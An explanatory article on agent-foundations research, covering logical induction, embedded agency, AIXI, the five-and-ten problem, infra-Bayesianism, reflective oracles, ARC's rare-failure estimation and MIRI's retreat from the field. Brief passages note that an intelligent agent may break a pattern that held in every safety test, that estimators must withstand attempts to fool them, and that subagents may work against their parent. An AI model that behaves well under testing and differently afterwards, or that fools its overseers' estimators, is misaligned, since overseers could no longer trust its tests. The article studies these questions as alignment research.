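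A logical inductor keeps a positive probability in the limit on every sentence that the axioms leave undecided, so it can add such a sentence as an axiom by conditioning on it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. Early on, the usual formula for conditional probability can give absurd results. If "S and T" is priced at 12 cents and T at 1 cent, the formula makes S 1,200% likely given T, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 100%.

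### Certainty from examples

Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true universal claim should approach certainty about the claim. Logical inductors fail this test because they never approach certainty that there is no contradiction at all, even though they come to expect none in proofs of any computable length.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can simultaneously satisfy Gaifman's condition, avoid extreme probabilities for sentences without a proof or refutation, and obey a very weak form of coherence in the limit. The conflict arises from the limiting probabilities of sentences of the form "M halts on every input", where M can be any program.

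Suppose M never halts on input 5. Then "M has not halted on input 5 after t steps" is true for every t, and anyone can check each instance. Gaifman's condition therefore requires certainty that M never halts on 5, so "M halts on every input" must have probability zero. If instead M halts on every input, no sound theory refutes that sentence, so its probability must be positive. The probability would thus be positive exactly when M halts on every input.

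A positive limit means that after some day the computed probability never falls below some fixed positive threshold. So "for every input, M eventually halts" would be equivalent to a sentence of the form "there is a day after which a checkable condition always holds". Computability theory shows that no such translation works for all programs.

A 2013 proposal by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and his colleagues kept Gaifman's condition, but no computation can even approximate the resulting distribution. Garrabrant and his co-authors wanted a method that a computer could run, so they gave up the condition. The loss seems tolerable, since a logical inductor still becomes nearly certain of each instance that an efficient program can list.

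### No timetable

All these results concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, no computable function gives, for every provable sentence and margin (such as 1%), a day after which the sentence's price is sure to stay within that margin of $1.

Suppose one could. Then, for any sentence, one could run two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day past the function's deadline for that margin on which the price is still too low. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't provable, its price settles below $1, so it must miss the deadline for a small enough margin, and the second search succeeds. Together, the searches would decide whether any sentence has a proof. For a theory that proves only truths about the whole numbers, this would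 solve the halting problem, since one could test sentences like "M halts". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves that problem.

The criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day either. A logical inductor remains one if every price is set to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. In 2016 Garrabrant and his co-authors gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture with "quite a bit of evidence" but no proof. The criterion would have allowed a price of 1 cent or 99 cents for it that year. It also doesn't settle the question that opens their paper, which is how much more confident mathematicians should have become in the twin prime conjecture after Yitang Zhang's theorem on gaps between primes.

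*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical induction gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no estimate of how much computation a given task requires. A theory that provided both might predict the results of some machine learning experiments, so researchers wouldn't have to run them.

Users can't direct the algorithm to a particular question. Someone who cares about one conjecture has to wait while it works through traders that deal in everything else. Savage's 1967 paper asked for a theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes, and logical induction doesn't provide one. It also doesn't replace the judgement that Savage relied on to choose what to consider. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could manage the computing resources and consult a partly trained inductor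 about which facts are related, but they call the idea speculative.

They reply that critics who call logical induction impractical should compare it with Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor of 1964, not with working software. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates by Bayes' rule. No computer can run it, yet the idea of pooling many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. Logical induction, by contrast, has an algorithm, and its limiting probabilities for a sequence of arbitrary bits are never lower than Solomonoff's by more than a constant factor.

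The comparison is fair as a defence of the theory's slowness, but it leaves out a difference in when mistakes count against the reasoner. Solomonoff's predictor receives each outcome before it predicts the next one, so a mistake counts against it immediately. A mispriced theorem doesn't count against the reasoner until the proof arrives. Until then, a trader with a limited budget may have to pass up many other bargains because its money is tied up in that theorem.

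### From beliefs to choices and usable estimates

Logical inductors assign probabilities to sentences but don't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar test to an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. Each hypothesis consists of recommended options and promised rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations deliver the high rewards promised.

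For instance, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 40 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if some remote digit of π is even. One hypothesis predicts that the tickets will pay 70 cents on average. They average 50 cents, so the agent stops relying on that hypothesis. Another hypothesis correctly predicts an average of 50 cents, so the agent learns to take the ticket without computing any digits.

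The theory also covers games, in which other players may predict what the agent will do. Assuming logical omniscience in such games can lead to contradictions, because the environment may contain a description of the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which shows that repeated play can settle on many different outcomes, including cooperative ones. The requirement to keep testing suits repeated bets better than decisions in which one mistake is irreversible.

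The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, wants estimates that people can use. Its heuristic estimators estimate a mathematical quantity without a proof and revise the estimate when someone points out a relevant fact. ARC's paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* concerns a property close to the self-trust of logical inductors, which is that today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates one expects to make later.

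The intended use is to predict rare failures. Testing an AI system on 10,000 inputs has only about a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low, using an estimator that withstands attempts to fool it.

In 2025, ARC reorganised its work around the more concrete goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling does, as it explained in *Competing with sampling*. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the underlying conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's internal structure can estimate it at least as well.

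ARC has since achieved this for one simple class of networks, as reported in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. These networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass numbers through successive layers of artificial neurons, and their connection weights are random. The method carries an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any input.

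Some neurons pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If the input to such a neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up 100 such outputs, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with -0.1. If the outputs are independent, the sum has mean 0 and variance 100 × 0.1² × 0.34 = 0.34, and the calculation can move on to the next layer.

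Outputs that share inputs are not independent, so ARC's method also tracks cumulants, a family of statistics that includes averages, variances and measures of how quantities vary together. ARC introduced this approach in 2022, but the details that made it accurate came only after the group set out to beat sampling. For wide networks, the estimates now beat sampling by a large margin. The AI systems whose failures ARC wants to predict are all trained, and training gives a network's weights a structure that random weights lack.

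## Agents that are part of the world they model

A logical inductor receives its theorems from outside and cannot affect them, whereas a cook, a company or an AI system is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties this causes, using two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with it only by pressing buttons and seeing pixels. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside her environment and has no controller. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can study and alter herself, and the world may contain copies of her.

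Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. They think researchers understand Alexei well through a model called AIXI, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it has seen so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^-n. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing well.

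Suppose only two programs still fit the evidence, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The left button earns 1 point under the shorter program, the right button earns 10 under the longer one, and nothing else earns anything. The expected score is 0.8 for left and 2 for right, so AIXI presses right.

AIXI can learn about any computable environment, but no computer can run AIXI, because that would require working out what every program eventually does. AIXI is therefore more powerful than anything in the worlds it considers, so those worlds cannot contain it.

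Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems. Decision theory is the problem of defining what it means for her to choose the best action when her choice is itself a fact about the world. Embedded world-models is the problem of how she can represent a world larger than herself. Robust delegation is the problem of building, or becoming, a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals. The self-trust of logical inductors addresses part of this problem, but only for beliefs. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole, as when a house-building agent creates a component whose only goal is to build stairs.

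### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Emmy's world is too big to be among her hypotheses, so realizability fails, but Bayes' rule still limits how much worse her predictions can be than those of any hypothesis she considers. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster loses 1 bit if it gave what happened a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. If a hypothesis starts with a prior of 1/8, Emmy always gives a sequence of observations at least an eighth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Her total loss can therefore exceed the hypothesis's by at most 3 bits, however long the sequence is and whatever produces it.

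This guarantees only that the reasoner does nearly as well as its best available hypothesis, which may still be poor. For example, a reasoner watching a fair coin might consider only "1/3 heads" and "2/3 heads", starting with even odds. Each head is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of the second, and each tail halves them. The odds therefore depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. With a fair coin, that lead reaches every whole number, positive and negative, infinitely often. When heads lead by seven, the reasoner is 99% sure of "2/3 heads". At some later point tails will lead by seven, and the reasoner will be 99% sure of "1/3 heads".

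After 1,000 tosses, the reasoner has about an 82% chance of being more than 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other. If exactly 500 tosses were heads, its forecasts have lost 85 bits more than a constant forecast of 50% would have. The guarantee still holds because both hypotheses did just as badly.

Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, proves a similar result for ranges of bias. If the reasoner allows only for biases above some minimum size, in either direction, it will almost certainly be convinced of a falsehood after enough tosses of a fair coin. The problem depends on symmetry, because when one false hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other, belief settles on the closer one. Adding "the coin is fair" to the list of hypotheses would also solve the problem, but the reasoner would have to know that this hypothesis was missing. Autzen cites the statisticians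 Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who say that in social science they have never seen anything close to a fully correct model chosen in advance.

Besides swinging beliefs, Demski and Garrabrant list other faults that may occur without realizability, including badly calibrated probabilities and wrong estimates of averages and causes. The guarantee also covers only predictions, not actions. An agent can predict the results of its own actions perfectly and still be wrong about everything it never tries. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

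The same fault arises in mathematics, where adding more hypotheses cannot fix it. No computable probability distribution is consistent with everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. If one were, a program could go through all sentences in turn, adding each sentence or its negation, whichever was more likely given the earlier ones. This would produce a complete and consistent set of answers, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can do this. So a reasoner who starts from a computable prior and conditions on each theorem as it arrives has no correct hypothesis to converge on.

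Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/2 to a conjecture S and, independently, 1/2 to a sentence T, not knowing that T is provable. Someone then proves "S implies T". This holds whether or not S is true, because T is a theorem, but it rules out the case where S is true and T is false, so the probability of S falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If U is another such theorem, a proof of "not S implies U" doubles the odds on S and brings its probability back to 1/2. Whoever controls the order of the proofs can use new theorems to push belief in S up and down indefinitely. These theorems never run out, because no program can separate all theorems from all refutable sentences, as it could if it gave every theorem a high probability and every refutable sentence a low one.

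Demski and Garrabrant allow that a specially built prior might work in a restricted domain. Logical induction doesn't update by Bayes' rule, and its prices always converge.

### Five dollars or ten

Alexei chooses by comparing the results of different button presses. Emmy will take only one action, and if she knows herself well she may know which. If she is offered a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is certain that she won't take the $10, she can't use Bayesian conditioning to work out what she would get if she did. She would have to divide the probability that she takes the $10 and gets a given outcome by the probability that she takes the $10. Both are zero, so the result is undefined.

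An agent that reasons by proof does worse. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent knows its own program and the program of its universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x dollars, and if I take the $10 I get y dollars". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and the $10 if the search ends without one.

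Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though that is plainly not the better choice. This follows from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. If a theory can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself. (Gödel's result about consistency is the case where P is a contradiction.) Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

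1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much, because the argument uses nothing but the two programs.
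5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Each step of the agent's reasoning is correct. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that the $10 would be worthless, and the proof works only because the agent rejects the $10. More thinking doesn't help, since the statement it proved is true.

The program could instead search for proofs about both bills from shortest to longest and act on the first it finds. Here it would take the $10, because the intended proof is very short. But in a complicated universe it would find a spurious proof first, because spurious proofs are also short and barely lengthen as the universe becomes harder to predict. A reader of the web edition, MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, suggested a weaker logic without the rule used in step 3. That might block this proof, but the agent would still need some account of what would happen if it took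 the $10.

### Uncertainty and experiment

Perhaps no real agent could be certain of its own actions, because even if it knows its program, it can't be sure that the hardware will run it correctly. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent 95% sure of being in the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake within that 95%. A little uncertainty prevents the division by zero without making the answer sensible. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore goes left because it expects that going right would mean being insane, with all the harm that insanity brings, and not because of anything about the path itself.

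A better repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns from experience what the $10 is worth. The agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment. Otherwise it could treat experiments as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

This works for the two bills, but not where other people can predict the agent. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. She wants someone who wouldn't steal even if sure of getting away with it. A rare random theft might go well, because she can't foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly. The agent would then conclude that stealing is worthwhile. If it made stealing its policy, she would see that in the program and not hire it. The experiment correctly measured the effect of an unpredictable theft, which differs from the effect of a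 policy of stealing.

A card game in the survey raises the same issue without any experiments. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that an unshown card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents each time. So she does best to commit beforehand to never showing her card, and to keep that commitment even when the card is low.

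Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, generalises this by having the agent do whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit it to. The theory solves the card game and many problems involving predictors. But the earlier self has to foresee every situation, as in Savage's "Look before you leap", and Emmy is too small to do that.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

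Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, addresses the failure of realizability by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. A hypothesis can then describe the part of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest open. The agent picks the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

For the coin, one such hypothesis is "the chance of heads is somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3", which includes the fair coin. The agent can therefore count on an average of at least 33 cents from a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. But its caution also makes it refuse to buy the ticket for 40 cents, although it would gain 10 cents on average with a fair coin. The theory relaxes realizability but doesn't remove it, because the truth must still lie inside one of the sets. Researchers have begun to build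 learning agents on this principle, as in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

### Putting AIXI inside its world

Other researchers have kept AIXI and tried to embed it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses the most direct method, having the agent predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Many people had assumed that this "joint AIXI" fails, but nobody had proved it. The method violates the realizability assumption because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe.

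Wyeth and Hutter prove that the predictor can fail even in a very simple environment that echoes each action back. For some sequences of actions, its confidence in the next echo falls short of certainty by a fixed margin infinitely often. The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 is a small correction, but it lets the predictor learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question. The practical importance of the failure is also unclear, because an adversary picks the actions in the proof and joint AIXI might never choose them.

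Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, restore realizability and let agents reason about each other. Two rock-paper-scissors players who each simulate the other never finish, because each simulation contains another. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program can consult the same oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. For example, a program might ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs each number half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

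With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can have hypotheses that include other agents like itself. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a computer can approximate an oracle of this kind with guesses that eventually settle, though nobody can say when. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but they say its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. The agent is therefore logically omniscient, unlike Emmy.

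*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, so what the agent learns about itself is evidence about other agents.

They apply this to the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed will defect, since defecting pays more whatever the twin does, and both end up with $1. The embedded agent expects its twin to make the same choice, so it compares $3 with $1 and cooperates.

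Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring short programs always leads to some reasoning of this kind, because a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents. They also prove that each agent comes to act almost optimally by its own beliefs if its hypotheses include the true universe. The result depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists object that one twin's choice doesn't affect the other's. Like its predecessors, the theory also assumes unlimited computation, so it applies to Emmy's reasoning about agents like her only if she has as much computing power as Alexei.

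### The programme after MIRI

MIRI no longer does this research. In early 2024 it made public communication and policy its main priority because its leaders doubted that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter*. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave to work independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic" that such work would produce significant results soon enough.

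The field has continued with less money and no central institution. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE to raise funds for several of the former staff, but it received relatively little, according to one of them in the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter. Demski reports in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that he spent part of 2025 working with four mentees on how one agent can trust another. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March 2026. AFFINE has organised a month-long seminar near Prague, with Demski and Wyeth among the mentors.

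Apart from the shortage of time, the most serious doubt about this work is that the people doing it can't tell whether they are getting closer to anything useful. Someone testing a new safety method on a trained model can count the failures before and after, but a theorem about reflective oracles can be correct and still have no bearing on any system anyone builds. Companies have built very capable AI systems without solving the five-and-ten problem, and evolution produced human brains without any understanding of these problems, as Demski and Garrabrant themselves note.

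Demski and Garrabrant reply that they never expected an AI system to fail by taking the $5. The example matters because it exposes a confusion about what choosing is, in a case too simple for anything else to be to blame. Developers who build powerful agents with confused concepts will be poorly placed to understand those agents, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that work on capabilities alone will clear up the confusion. Demski has since argued, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Tests alone are a weak argument for the safety of an intelligent agent, because the agent can break a pattern that has held in every test so far.

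That is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that this line of research will supply one. The embedded versions of AIXI have made real progress on self-reference, but all of it assumes unlimited computing power, which Emmy lacks. One supporter, commenting on MIRI's decision, argued for keeping the research alive so that it would be ready when AI systems could help with it. AI systems have since settled major open problems such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But that hypothesis was stated exactly, so anyone could try to prove or refute it. AFFINE, in an account of its seminar, calls the study of alignment "pre-paradigmatic" and says that researchers have not yet stated its core problems satisfactorily.
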